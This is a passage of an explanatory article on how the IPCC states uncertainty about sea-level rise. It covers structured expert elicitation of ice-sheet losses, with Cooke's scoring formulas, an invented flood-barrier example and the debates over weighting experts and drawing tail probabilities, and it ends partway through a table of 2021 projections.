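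Budescu also thinks that the IPCC's definitions are part of the problem. He and other researchers drew new boundaries from the everyday meanings that American participants gave to the words. About 40 per cent of British and Australian readings agreed with the new boundaries, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's. He recommends adopting boundaries of this kind, removing the overlaps between categories, and printing a range every time a term appears. One drawback of new boundaries is that "very likely" would no longer mean what it meant in earlier reports.

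Numbers can also show how far experts agree. In the 2009 experiment, some volunteers saw the IPCC's full range beside each word and others saw a narrower one, such as a span of ten percentage points for "likely". Those who saw the narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggested that authors could write "likely (66%–85%)" for one finding and "likely (80%–90%)" for another with better evidence and less disagreement. Readers would then learn something about the state of knowledge without a second scale. However, the experiment tested understanding, and the volunteers did not have to say how far they trusted the scientists or make a decision with money at stake.

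Printing "about 66%" beside the likely range in 2013 would have been easy and would probably have prevented most of the misreadings that Kopp and colleagues found. It would not have helped with the sentence about Antarctica, because the authors had no probability to print.

### The advice the IPCC had already accepted

Three years before the 2013 report, outside reviewers told the IPCC to state its probabilities in numbers as well as words. In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, had asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the panel worked. The request followed public disputes about the panel's impartiality and the accuracy of its 2007 reports. The best-known error in those reports was a statement that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

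The reviewers found that the three working groups described uncertainty differently. The physical science group relied mostly on likelihood, the impacts group mostly on confidence, and the mitigation group only on ratings of evidence and agreement. The reviewers criticized the impacts group most sharply, because its summary gave "high confidence" to claims with little evidence behind them. One was that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall "by up to 50%" by 2020. The reviewers pointed out that "up to" makes such a claim almost impossible to refute. They thought authors should give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes, explain how they arrived at each rating, and use formal expert elicitation where practical.

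In October 2010, the panel met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to all six of the review's recommendations on uncertainty, according to the IPCC's *Decisions taken by the Panel at its 32nd Session* (2010). It put them into effect through new guidance for authors by Mastrandrea and colleagues. The change in how the IPCC presented numbers was modest. It still published a key matching words to percentages, which the 2009 experiment had found to be of little help, and in 2016 Budescu was still asking it to print the percentages wherever the words appeared.

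The new guidance gave conflicting advice on disputed catastrophes, since it discouraged probabilities where the evidence was weak but encouraged formal elicitation of expert judgement. The 2013 sea-level authors followed the first part when they declined to give a probability for an Antarctic collapse. But they used their own informal judgement to turn the models' 90 per cent range into a two-thirds range, although the reviewers had cited research in which informal procedures, especially those that aim for consensus, gave less weight to extreme outcomes than formal ones did.

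## How does expert elicitation work, and what did it say about the ice sheets?

Formal expert elicitation can provide a probability when no agreed model can. Analysts ask specialists for probabilities under fixed rules, then combine the answers using a formula that everyone accepted beforehand. The outside reviewers had recommended this method to the IPCC in 2010.

Ice-sheet researchers used a procedure that Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed in the 1980s. It is called the classical model because it treats each expert as a hypothesis to test, as in classical statistics. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) contrasts it with methods that push a group towards consensus. Cooke's experts have to agree only on the method for combining their answers, and can still disagree about the ice.

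### From test questions to weights

Analysts usually choose experts by their recent publications, and look for a spread of specialisms and institutions. About six experts is the practical minimum, and having more than 20 improves the combined answer little. The experts receive a briefing and often try some practice questions. They then estimate a median, a 5th percentile and a 95th percentile for each unknown quantity. They think the true value has a 1-in-20 chance of being below the 5th percentile and a 1-in-20 chance of being above the 95th.

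Some questions are targets, whose answers nobody knows, such as how much Greenland's meltwater will add to sea level by 2100. The others are test questions, to which only the analysts know the answers. One asked how much mass Iceland's nine main ice caps had gained or lost per square metre in 2009–10. Nobody expects glaciologists to remember such figures, but those who judge uncertainty well will give ranges that contain the true values about as often as their stated confidence implies.

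The calibration score measures this. An expert's three percentiles create four intervals, and over many questions the true answers should fall into them in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analysts count the actual proportions, s, over M test questions and compute

D = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Calibration = the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × M × D

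The chi-square distribution describes how far counts stray from their expected values by chance. A calibration score is therefore roughly the chance that an expert with accurate percentiles would do at least as badly as the expert being scored. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so a second score rewards precision. For each question, the analysts mark out a range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true answer, with a margin of 10 per cent at each end. They work out what share of that range, r, each of the expert's four intervals takes up:

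Information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

The result is zero for an expert who spreads the probability evenly, and it rises as the probability becomes more concentrated. The analysts average it over the questions.

An expert's weight is calibration multiplied by information, divided by the total for all the experts so that the weights add up to one. Anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off gets zero. The combined distribution is the weighted average

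F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + w₃F₃(x) + …

where F₁(x) is the first expert's probability that the true value lies below x, and so on. Calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands and information scores by a factor of about three, so calibration mostly decides the weights. With the cut-off in place, experts can maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they actually believe.

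### Testing the city's glaciologists

The method could help the coastal city decide whether to build its flood barrier. Expert A put the chance of a sea-level rise above 1.5 metres at 1 in 1,000, while Expert B put it at 1 in 10. The barrier was worth building if B deserved more than one-eleventh of the weight between them. Suppose the city's analysts add a third glaciologist, C, and give all three experts ten test questions whose answers are percentages. The numbers are again invented.

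| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in each of the four intervals | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Typical answer (5th, 50th, 95th percentile) | 40, 50, 60 | 30, 50, 70 | 45, 50, 55 |
| Information | 1.15 | 0.55 | 1.76 |
| Calibration × information | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.003 |
| Weight, with a cut-off at 0.01 | 44% | 56% | 0 |

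For B, the proportions are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so D is 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044. Multiplying by 2 × 10 gives 0.89, and a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 0.89 with probability 0.83. That is the highest possible score on ten questions, because matching the expected proportions exactly would require half an answer in each outer interval. On a scale from 0 to 100, each of B's middle intervals takes up 20 per cent and each outer one 30 per cent, so the information score is 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.3), or 0.55.

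C gave the narrowest ranges and missed the true answer on six of the ten questions, so C gets no weight. A gets 44 per cent and B gets 56 per cent. The weighted chance of a rise above 1.5 metres is 0.44 × 0.001 + 0.56 × 0.1, or about 5.6 per cent. The city builds the barrier because B's weight is above the one-eleventh needed to justify it. If B had done as badly as C, A would have had all the weight and the city would not have built.

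The analysts would not see B's one-in-ten chance, because they ask for only three percentiles. Suppose A gives 34, 50 and 66 centimetres for the rise by 2100, and B gives 34, 50 and 200. The standard procedure spreads each expert's probability evenly between those points and out to the ends of the range. A's chance of more than 1.5 metres then becomes about 2 per cent, B's becomes 20 per cent and the combined figure is 12 per cent, twice what the experts believe. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* (2017) found the same difficulty in real projections of Antarctic ice loss, which depended considerably on how analysts turned experts' answers into probability curves, especially in the tails.

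Small differences in calibration scores do not mean much either. Hanea and Nane describe two invented experts who gave identical ranges, except that one got four medians exactly right. Those exact hits were counted in the lower interval, which cut that expert's score from 0.83 to 0.39. Other scoring methods do not use the four intervals. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compared five measures on 6,864 estimates from 49 studies that had used Cooke's method. The measures behaved differently, so an expert's weight depends partly on which measure is used.

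### The first ice-sheet elicitation

Jonathan Bamber, a glaciologist, and Willy Aspinall, an elicitation specialist, both at the University of Bristol, applied the method to ice sheets before the 2013 IPCC report. For *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (Bamber and Aspinall, 2013), they approached 26 leading experts in 2010. Fourteen replied, and 13 of those answered the same questions again in 2012. The survey had only four test questions, and Bamber and Aspinall acknowledged they would have liked more.

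The experts estimated how fast each ice sheet would be raising the sea in 2100 under the warming they expected. Their combined warming estimate was about 3.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. The median rate for the ice sheets together was 5.4 millimetres a year, with a 5 per cent chance of 17.6 or more. Bamber and Aspinall assumed the rate would rise in a straight line from 0.9 millimetres a year, and calculated that the ice sheets would add 29 centimetres by 2100, with a 90 per cent range of 10 to 84. Adding glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater gave a range of 33 to 132 centimetres.

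To add up the losses from three ice sheets, analysts need to know whether large losses tend to occur together. Bamber and Aspinall set the correlations themselves, guided by the experts' rankings of climate drivers. They used 0.7 between Greenland and West Antarctica, which the same warming would affect, and −0.2 between East Antarctica and each of the others. More extreme correlations hardly changed the median total but did change the upper tail.

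Between the 2010 and 2012 rounds, the experts' upper limit for West Antarctica's contribution to sea level rise increased from 10.5 to 16.9 millimetres a year, while the central value stayed almost the same. Reporting only the median would have hidden this change of opinion.

### The 2018 workshops

Bamber and Aspinall repeated the exercise on a larger scale with Cooke, Michael Oppenheimer and Robert Kopp. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reports on two two-day workshops, one in Washington with 13 experts and one near London with nine. Another nine experts were invited, but four could not attend and five did not want to.

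The participants discussed the questions as a group, then answered alone, which took six to eight hours. They had 16 test questions. On the second day they saw provisional results and could revise their answers, though few did. The analysts later set aside answers from two people who had misread the questions.

The experts worked with two temperature paths, which levelled off in 2100 at 2 °C and 5 °C above pre-industrial levels. Using temperatures rather than emissions scenarios kept disagreement about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide from affecting their answers. For each ice sheet they estimated snowfall, meltwater runoff and discharge (ice flowing into the sea) up to 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Bamber and colleagues then added the ice-sheet results to existing projections for the other causes of sea-level rise.

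| Rise by 2100, in centimetres | 2 °C path | 5 °C path |
|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets, median | 26 | 51 |
| Ice sheets, 5th to 95th percentile | 3 to 81 | 7 to 178 |
| Total sea level, median | 69 | 111 |
| Total sea level, 17th to 83rd percentile | 49 to 98 | 79 to 174 |
| Total sea level, 5th to 95th percentile | 36 to 126 | 62 to 238 |

On the 5 °C path, a total rise of 2 metres falls between the 83rd and 95th percentiles of the experts' combined answers, which implies a 5 to 17 per cent chance of a larger rise. Under emissions that lead to roughly similar warming, the top of the IPCC's 2013 likely range was 0.98 metres. Most of the difference comes from the ice sheets. After Bamber and colleagues adjusted their figures to match the IPCC's temperatures, their 83rd percentile for the ice sheets was 94 centimetres, compared with 35 in the 2013 report.

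This time the experts also judged how strongly the processes were linked. For example, the analysts asked how likely Greenland's runoff was to exceed its 95th percentile if its discharge had exceeded its own 95th percentile. The answer would be 5 per cent if the two were unrelated, but experts who saw a strong link could put it at 80 per cent. The usual bell-curve model of correlation cannot represent such a strong link between extremes, because in that model extreme values become independent of each other however closely the ordinary values move together.

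The links between processes matter most at the high end of the range. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) re-analysed the same answers in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*. They calculated that, on the 5 °C path, the chance of the ice sheets alone adding more than 2 metres to sea level by 2100 was 1 per cent if every process was independent and 4.8 per cent with the experts' links included. The median contribution fell slightly when the links were included, from 48 to 44 centimetres.

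### How much rests on a few experts

Only eight of the 20 scored experts passed the calibration cut-off of 0.01, and the lowest score was about 1 in 70 million. Low scores are normal in such studies, and reflect the difficulty of judging uncertainty more than the experts' knowledge of glaciology. Hanea and Nane found that 73 per cent of 322 experts in earlier applications of the method scored below 0.05, compared with under 7 per cent of the distributions that combined experts' answers.

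The supplement to Bamber and colleagues combines the same expert answers in several ways. All the figures are for the ice sheets in 2100 on the 5 °C path. They leave out the 8 centimetres or so that the published totals include for losses continuing at the 2000–2010 rate.

| Who counts, and how | Median (cm) | 95th percentile (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight experts who passed, weighted by score | 43 | 170 |
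| The same eight, weighted equally | 46 | 179 |
| Top two experts only, weighted by score, processes independent | 51 | 130 |
| All 20 experts, weighted equally, processes independent | 81 | 177 |

The weighting of the eight experts who passed hardly affects the estimates, but using only the top two instead of all 20 lowers the median by 30 centimetres and the 95th percentile by 47. A trial with nine experts after the 2012 round had shown the same pattern at 3 °C of warming, where the median was 58 centimetres with equal weights and 31 when two experts had all the weight. Scoring lowered the estimates in all of these comparisons, so it cannot have produced the long upper tail.

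On the 16 test questions, the combined answers of the eight weighted experts had a calibration score of 0.63, against 0.13 for all 20 experts weighted equally, and their ranges were narrower. But the analysts had calculated the weights from those same questions, which favours the weighted result.

Experts 3 and 14 in the anonymous list held 28 and 30 per cent of the weight. According to Kurowicka and colleagues, Expert 3 expected an average of 79 centimetres from the ice sheets and Expert 14 expected 43. The differences were larger at the 95th percentile, which was just under a metre for Expert 8 and 2.1 metres for Expert 12. The published figure of 178 centimetres combines the judgments of eight experts, whose estimates differed by more than a factor of two.

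Bamber and colleagues tested their results by removing one expert at a time, and called the results very robust. By their measure, removing Expert 3 or Expert 14 changed the combined distribution about twice as much as removing anyone else, though still by less than the typical gap between one expert and the group. They were also reassured by the general agreement between the American and European panels. But the panels agreed more on the rough size of the total than on which ice sheet would cause it. The best-scoring combination from each panel gave similar medians, 48 and 42 centimetres, while the Americans' 95th percentile was 100 centimetres for Greenland and 68 for West Antarctica, and the Europeans' was 53 and 106.

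### Surveys without test questions

An easier approach is to ask many more people and count their answers equally. Horton, Khan and colleagues (2020) surveyed 106 experts for *Estimating global mean sea-level rise and its uncertainties by 2100 and 2300*, repeating a survey from five years before. The experts' likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 was 30 to 65 centimetres under low emissions and 63 to 132 centimetres under high emissions. The workshops' range for the 5 °C path was 79 to 174 centimetres.

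The respondents gave a 45 per cent chance that the rise would exceed 98 centimetres under high emissions, up from 42 per cent in the earlier survey. The IPCC's likely range from 2013 implied a chance of about 17 per cent. The workshop's median of 111 centimetres implies a chance of more than 50 per cent. Both groups therefore thought the IPCC's range was too low, but they disagreed about how much too low it was.

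A survey of this size depends less on the views of two or three people, but there is no evidence from it that the respondents judge uncertainty well, and most specialists who take Cooke's tests do not. The survey and the workshops also probably drew on some of the same evidence. Horton and colleagues traced the survey's higher upper estimates to recent studies of marine ice cliff instability, and Bamber and colleagues thought their workshop experts had probably responded to some of the same research. Rob DeConto, who co-wrote the model study that brought cliff collapse into sea-level projections, sat on the Washington panel. Their agreement therefore adds less than it would if the experts had drawn on separate evidence.

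### Numbers for processes that models left out

A computer model of an ice sheet either includes cliff collapse or omits it, but experts can give the mechanism, say, a one-in-five chance of mattering this century and widen their ranges to match. The 2018 elicitation results fit this account. Tamsin Edwards and other researchers had projected Antarctica's contribution to sea level rise with and without cliff collapse. The elicited range lay between the two projections, with a median closer to the one without collapse.

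The experts also gave reasons for their judgments, which Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) reported in *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*. For this century, the largest uncertainty was surface melting in Greenland and, in Antarctica, how long the floating ice shelves would keep holding back the ice behind them. East Antarctica's ice flow became important only in the next century, and only on the hotter path.

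Elicitation could not supply knowledge that the experts lacked. When the 2018 participants judged whether West Antarctica's recent losses came from natural variability or from outside influences such as warming, seven leaned towards variability, seven towards outside influences, and eight gave answers in between. The combined ranges were also wider than in 2012, despite six more years of observations and better models. Bamber and colleagues call this negative learning. As glaciologists came to understand more ways the ice could respond, they became less sure how much of it would be lost.

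## How far can elicited tail probabilities be trusted?

Bamber and Aspinall used answers they collected from experts in 2012 to calculate a 1-in-20 chance that the ice sheets would add more than 84 centimetres to sea level by 2100. De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, reanalysed the same answers and got 53 centimetres for the same probability, so the gap comes entirely from the method of analysis.

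### Drawing a tail through three points

The experts gave only three percentiles for each ice sheet's rate in 2100, and none gave a figure for the total rise. To estimate the total, Bamber and Aspinall had to set the correlations, assume the rate increased in a straight line, and draw a complete probability curve for each ice sheet.

They chose log-normal curves, which have a short lower tail and a long upper one. An ordinary log-normal curve cannot go below zero, but an ice sheet can gain mass and lower the sea, so the curve needs an offset:

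Y = τ + e^X

Here Y is the rate of sea-level rise, X follows a bell curve, and τ (tau) is the lowest value Y can take. The experts did not supply τ. De Vries and van de Wal first chose it so that each fitted curve passed exactly through all three percentiles, then tried setting it to −3 millimetres a year for every ice sheet.

| Treatment of the 2012 answers | Median total (cm) | 95th percentile (cm) |
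|---|---|---|
| Bamber and Aspinall's published result | 29 | 84 |
| Same weights, floor set for an exact fit | 29 | 117 |
| Same weights, floor of −3 mm a year | not reported | 70 |
| All 13 experts equal, different pooling method | 35 | 53 |

A guess about the lowest possible outcome, or floor, changes the estimates of the highest outcomes because a log-normal curve grows by ratios above its floor. For West Antarctica, the combined 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles were 0.19, 1.56 and 16.94 millimetres a year. A floor of 0.06 lets the curve fit all three exactly, and the 95th percentile is then about 11 times as far above the floor as the median is. With a floor of −3, it is only about four times as far. The first curve therefore climbs much faster beyond the 95th percentile. At the 1-in-100 level, which nobody had asked the experts about, the first curve gives about 46 millimetres a year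 and the second about 21.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied that their software fitted the curves without an externally chosen τ and set upper and lower limits from the spread of the whole group's answers. They accepted that other curves were possible. Their method still relies on an assumption about the curve, which is built into the software, so the Dutch estimate that anything from 70 to 120 centimetres is consistent with the experts' answers stands.

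The 2018 workshops asked about changes up to fixed dates, which made the straight-line assumption unnecessary, but the analysts still had to draw the curves themselves.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging percentiles

The 53 centimetres came from a different way of combining the experts' answers. De Vries and van de Wal gave all 13 experts equal weight and used the spread of their answers at each percentile, without merging them into one set of numbers. They called the result a consensus distribution. Bamber and colleagues objected that this was an unorthodox way to average percentiles, which they described as a common student mistake.

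Averaging experts' percentiles is a mistake, most clearly when the experts disagree completely. Suppose one glaciologist is sure that the sea will rise by 40 to 60 centimetres and another is sure that it will rise by 140 to 160. Averaging their percentiles gives 90 to 110 centimetres, which both consider impossible, while averaging their probabilities gives an even chance of each original range. Averaging percentiles can also understate the tail when experts disagree less sharply. If Expert A's 95th percentile is 66 centimetres and Expert B's is 200, the average is 133. But B gives a 10 per cent chance to a rise of more than 150 centimetres and A gives almost none, so averaging their probabilities puts the 95th percentile at about 150.

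To support their argument, Bamber and colleagues averaged percentiles in 33 expert panels and compared the results with the true answers to each panel's test questions. The results were poor enough to reject at the usual 5 per cent significance level in 18 panels, and at the 0.1 per cent level in nine of those.

De Vries and van de Wal (2016), in *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall*, conceded that "consensus distribution" was probably the wrong name, since half the experts would go higher than their central line and half would go lower. So 53 centimetres is roughly what the median expert would call a 1-in-20 outcome, while 84 centimetres is the 1-in-20 level of a single curve that merges the experts' views. A planner who wants one probability needs a number from the merged curve, and the Dutch method is not a good substitute.

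Two of their other complaints still stand after the exchange. Only five of the 13 experts had a weight that mattered, which they thought too few to represent "the experts" without some discussion. They also could not reproduce the published averages, even the equally weighted ones, from the published answers, and suspected that one of the tables was wrong. In their 2015 paper, however, they wrongly said that the weights drew on experts' ratings of their own expertise. Bamber and Aspinall had collected those ratings but not used them, and found no correlation between them and the test scores, which is a good reason to test experts.

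### What the test questions can show

Performance weighting assumes that people who judge uncertainty well for known quantities will also do so for unknown ones. Analysts can partly check this by cross-validation, in which they calculate the weights from some of the test questions and score the combined answers on the rest. Eggstaff and colleagues did this for every possible split of the questions in 62 studies, and Bamber and colleagues cite the results as ample support for performance weighting. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) cite a later cross-validation by Colson and Cooke, in which performance weights had the better overall score in 26 of 33 studies conducted after 2006.

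The overall score multiplies accuracy by informativeness. On the held-out questions in the later study, the performance-weighted combinations were less accurate than the equally weighted ones but about twice as informative. That tradeoff suits someone who wants a usable central range better than someone worried about the tail, because narrow ranges with lower accuracy leave more outcomes outside them.

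Cooke and colleagues also compared single best guesses, which concern the middle of the distribution. The median of a performance-weighted combination did better than the median of an equally weighted one, and both did better than a plain average of the experts' medians.

The 2018 elicitation used 16 test questions, too few to show much about how accurate experts are in the tails. On average, an expert with accurate percentiles would have 0.8 of the 16 true answers fall above their 95th percentile, while an expert whose "1-in-20" events really happen one time in ten would have 1.6. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

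The test questions also concern things that somebody has since measured, and nobody has a scored record of forecasting the collapse of an ice sheet. Bamber and colleagues reply that "we can validate the experts who assess the uncertainties" even where nobody can validate the models. This is a strong argument about overconfidence, which seems to be a general habit. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* cites 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions in which people's ranges were consistently too narrow. An expert who is overconfident about Icelandic ice caps is probably overconfident about Antarctica too. But we can't tell from an expert's answers about Iceland whether that expert is right to believe in cliff collapse.

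Agreement among experts is weak evidence when they have read the same papers and used the same models. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the average of n experts' estimates is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9 independent estimates, and adding more experts could never raise the number above two. Agreement has also misled physicists, who have far better data than glaciologists. Morgan shows that for more than two decades the recommended values for the speed of light had uncertainty ranges that excluded the present best value.

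### Who is on the panel

M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has run elicitations on climate since the 1990s and criticizes how others use them. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan's 2014 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, treats elicitation as a valuable addition to other evidence. Morgan considers it proper when a decision has to be made before research can settle the question, but improper as a cheap replacement for that research. The subject must also be one that people can have some skill at predicting. Morgan doubts that such skill exists for many questions that depend on how individuals and societies behave, however much the experts know.

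Tail estimates also depend on how the interviewer asks for them. In one of Morgan's worked examples, a colleague says a drive to the airport could take at most 45 minutes. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute trip and raises the maximum to 65. Morgan recommends asking for the extremes first and the best estimate last, because people who start from a best estimate set their extremes too close to it.

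Morgan selects experts to cover every major school of thought, without trying to match how many experts belong to each. That is sensible for mapping the range of opinion, but if analysts then average the panel, the result depends on how many experts from each school were invited. The coastal city's flood barrier is worth building if Expert B's view gets more than one-eleventh of the weight. On a panel of ten with equal weights, one member who thinks like B and nine who think like A would justify it. Adding two more members who think like A would reduce B's share to one-twelfth, and the city would not build, even though there was no new evidence about ice.

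Weighting experts by performance reduces the influence of who was invited, but it cannot correct for people who did not take part. Half of the 26 experts whom Bamber and Aspinall approached are missing from the 2012 answers.

### One curve or many

Morgan generally prefers to show each expert's judgement separately. If experts hold different theories of how a system works, the average may represent nobody's view. Morgan also argues that averaging is wrong when the result will feed into a strongly non-linear model, where a small change in the input can produce a very large change in the output. Analysts can instead run the model once for each expert and compare the results.

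*Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple* (Morgan, 2015) shows how averaging expert probabilities can hide disagreement. Its example is a set of interviews in the mid-2000s with 12 scientists about the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. For warming of more than 4 °C by 2100, eight of them gave a collapse of the circulation a probability clearly above zero, and three of those put it above 40 per cent. An average would have described neither those three nor the four who saw almost no risk. The psychologists Bolger and Rowe had argued that policy commonly needs a single representation of an uncertain quantity. Morgan replied that policymakers commonly want one, but should not hide behind a procedure that "masks important disagreements".

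But the city still has to decide whether to build the barrier, and officials who receive a dozen curves will weight them somehow, probably by the experts' reputations or by which answer suits the budget. Cooke (2014) complains in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change* that people often invoke deep uncertainty to stop anyone from quantifying at all. He adds that Frank Knight, after whom the idea is named, envisaged a scientific way of measuring subjective uncertainty. Publishing the individual curves beside the pooled one can serve both sides. The ice-sheet studies did this in their supplements, which few planners read but which let the Dutch critics rework the answers.

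### Evidence, or a second opinion?

Elicitations pose a further difficulty for the IPCC, which assesses published research and does none of its own. A published elicitation takes the form of research, but it consists of specialists judging the same literature that IPCC authors have to judge. If IPCC authors count it as a separate line of evidence beside the ice-sheet models, they count the models twice, because the specialists had read about them too. Some of the same people have also worked on both elicitations and IPCC reports, including Oppenheimer and Kopp.

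The IPCC relies on its own authors to rate confidence and likelihood. Its sixth assessment reproduces a diagram by Mach and other researchers (2017) that shows how the authors apply expert judgement to these ratings, but nobody tests how well they do this.

Oppenheimer, Little and Cooke argue in *Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change* (2016) that judgement is unavoidable, both inside the models and in the statistics applied to sets of models. On this view, the IPCC can choose only whether outsiders can trace that judgement. In Princeton University's *New tool puts a consistent value on experts' uncertainty on climate change* (2016), Oppenheimer said that the IPCC's 2007 decision to give no figure for Antarctica followed no traceable procedure, and that the 2013 figures still rested on the informal judgement of a few participants.

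Cooke puts it more harshly in *The Iceman Cometh*, a commentary from his research institute, Resources for the Future, which compares the IPCC's method to a "bunch of guys/gals sitting around a table". Cooke argues that people who have to agree will settle on the likely part of the range, where agreement is easier. The US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted a scale of probability words similar to the IPCC's in 1976 and dropped it a few years later, because nobody had checked whether events rated 70 per cent probable happened 70 per cent of the time. Most specialists who take Cooke's tests score badly, and there is no obvious reason why IPCC authors would do better.

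The 2016 paper proposes using probabilistic inversion to combine expert judgements with model results. Analysts weight many runs of an ice-sheet model so that together they reproduce the experts' percentiles. The weights show which physical assumptions the experts' beliefs imply. If the experts' 95th percentile is higher than every run, no weights can reproduce it, which shows that the experts believe in something the model omits. This answers part of the complaint about second-hand judgement, because it shows how the experts' opinions relate to the physics. Claudia Tebaldi, a climate scientist who was not involved, told Princeton University that the IPCC would need collaborators with the right skills, and that research groups might have to adopt the method first.

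Others go further in treating judgement as evidence. Lam and Majszak (2022) call it a genuine scientific output in research on climate tipping points, because experts help identify the tipping points as well as estimate their odds. Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson (2016) want structured elicitation to be central to the local projections that planners use. Al Khourdajie (2025), an essay mainly about AI tools in climate assessments, lists expert elicitation among the synthesis methods that are more structured than a traditional literature review.

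The IPCC could run its own expert elicitations or only assess those that others publish. If it ran its own, it could test its authors and publish their answers, but it would come close to doing original research. If it only assesses published elicitations, it depends on others having done the work, and for ice sheets that has meant relying on very few panels. Assessing published elicitations fits the present rules better. It requires IPCC authors to treat an elicitation as a record of what informed people believed at a certain date, and not to count its agreement with the models as independent support.

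### Disagreement and probability

The 2012 answers are a much more stable guide to how far the experts disagreed than to the probabilities themselves. When de Vries and van de Wal removed the highest and lowest answers, their central figure for the 95th percentile moved from 53 to 52 centimetres. The middle half of the experts' estimates of that percentile ran from 38 to 77 centimetres. Whichever curve the analysts preferred, the experts agreed fairly well about the low end of the range and disagreed far more about the high end.

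Even that spread may understate the uncertainty, because experts can share a mistake and a single expert may not hold a definite probability. In an experiment reported in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?*, climate scientists chose between bets on climate sensitivity. Some made choices that no single set of probabilities could explain, but an elicitation that required a 95th percentile would still record a single number for each of them.

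How much this matters depends on the decision. If the city's barrier costs 100 million dollars, it pays for itself when the chance of a rise above 1.5 metres is more than 1 per cent. The pooled estimate was 5.6 per cent, so building would be justified even if that were five times too high. If the barrier cost 500 million dollars, the threshold would be 5 per cent, and the decision would depend on how the experts were weighted and on the curve the analysts drew through three points.

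## How did the IPCC bring low-confidence outcomes into its main figures?

In 2019, a few months after Bamber and colleagues published their workshop results, the IPCC used the results in a special report on the ocean and the world's snow and ice. The IPCC's physical-science and impacts working groups wrote the report together, so it combined sea-level projections with advice on using them.

The projections for 2100 changed only a little. The 2013 figures stayed the same for everything except Antarctica, whose central contribution under high emissions rose from 4 to 12 centimetres. The likely range for total sea level rise went from 0.49–0.95 metres to 0.58–1.07 metres, relative to the 1995–2014 average. The authors also defined "likely range" as exactly the 17th to 83rd percentiles, to prevent another misreading.

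The treatment of later centuries changed much more. According to Kopp and colleagues, the special report described Antarctica's evolution after 2100 as "characterized by deep uncertainty", because ice-sheet models did not represent some of the physics realistically. The sea-level figure in its Summary for Policymakers ran to 2300, with fainter shading after 2100 to mark lower confidence. Bars beside the curves gave estimates for 2300 based on the workshop experts' answers. A figure in the underlying chapter had similar bars for 2100, but the summary had none for that year, which most planners use.

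The special report was also the IPCC's first attempt to explain how planners might choose among its projections. According to the report, people planning investments that are easy to change later often prefer the likely range. People deciding on critical infrastructure also consider higher values, in this case more than 1.1 metres of sea level rise by 2100 under high emissions, including values from lower-confidence methods such as expert elicitation. This advice describes what planners do, so it stays within the IPCC's rule against prescribing policy.

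### Four estimates of the same rise

The IPCC produced a new set of projections for its sixth assessment in 2021. It ran the calculation with several methods of projecting ice loss and reported how far the results differed, without trying to decide which method was right.

The IPCC started with the less disputed causes of sea-level rise, namely the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of mountain glaciers and changes in water stored on land. It then added the ice sheets' contribution, estimated in four ways. Two estimates came from international projects that each combine many ice-sheet models. The third used a single Antarctic model, by Rob DeConto and colleagues, in which tall ice cliffs can collapse. The fourth used experts' answers from the 2018 workshops.

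This gave four probability curves for total sea-level rise. The IPCC then drew two probability boxes. One, which it gave medium confidence, enclosed only the two curves from the groups of models. The other also enclosed the curves from the cliff model and the elicitation. The IPCC gave it low confidence because there was limited evidence for cliff collapse and little agreement about it.

Finally, they took a range from each box, running from the lowest 17th percentile of any curve inside it to the highest 83rd percentile. This range contains the interval between the 17th and 83rd percentiles of every curve in the box, and that interval holds 66 per cent of the curve's probability. So whichever curve is right, the true value has at least a 66 per cent chance of lying in the range. This matches the IPCC's published definition of "likely", and they no longer had to widen the range by informal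 judgement as they had in 2013.

The table shows the result for very high emissions, using figures from the IPCC's sea-level chapter rounded to a tenth of a metre. Each cell gives a central estimate, followed by the 17th to 83rd percentile range.

| Source of the ice-sheet estimate | Rise by 2100 (m) | Rise by 2150 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of ice-sheet models (medium confidence) | 0.8 (0.6–1.0) | 1.4 (1.0–1.9) |
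| Model with cliff collapse | 1.0 (0.8–1.2) | 3.5 (2.6–4.8) |
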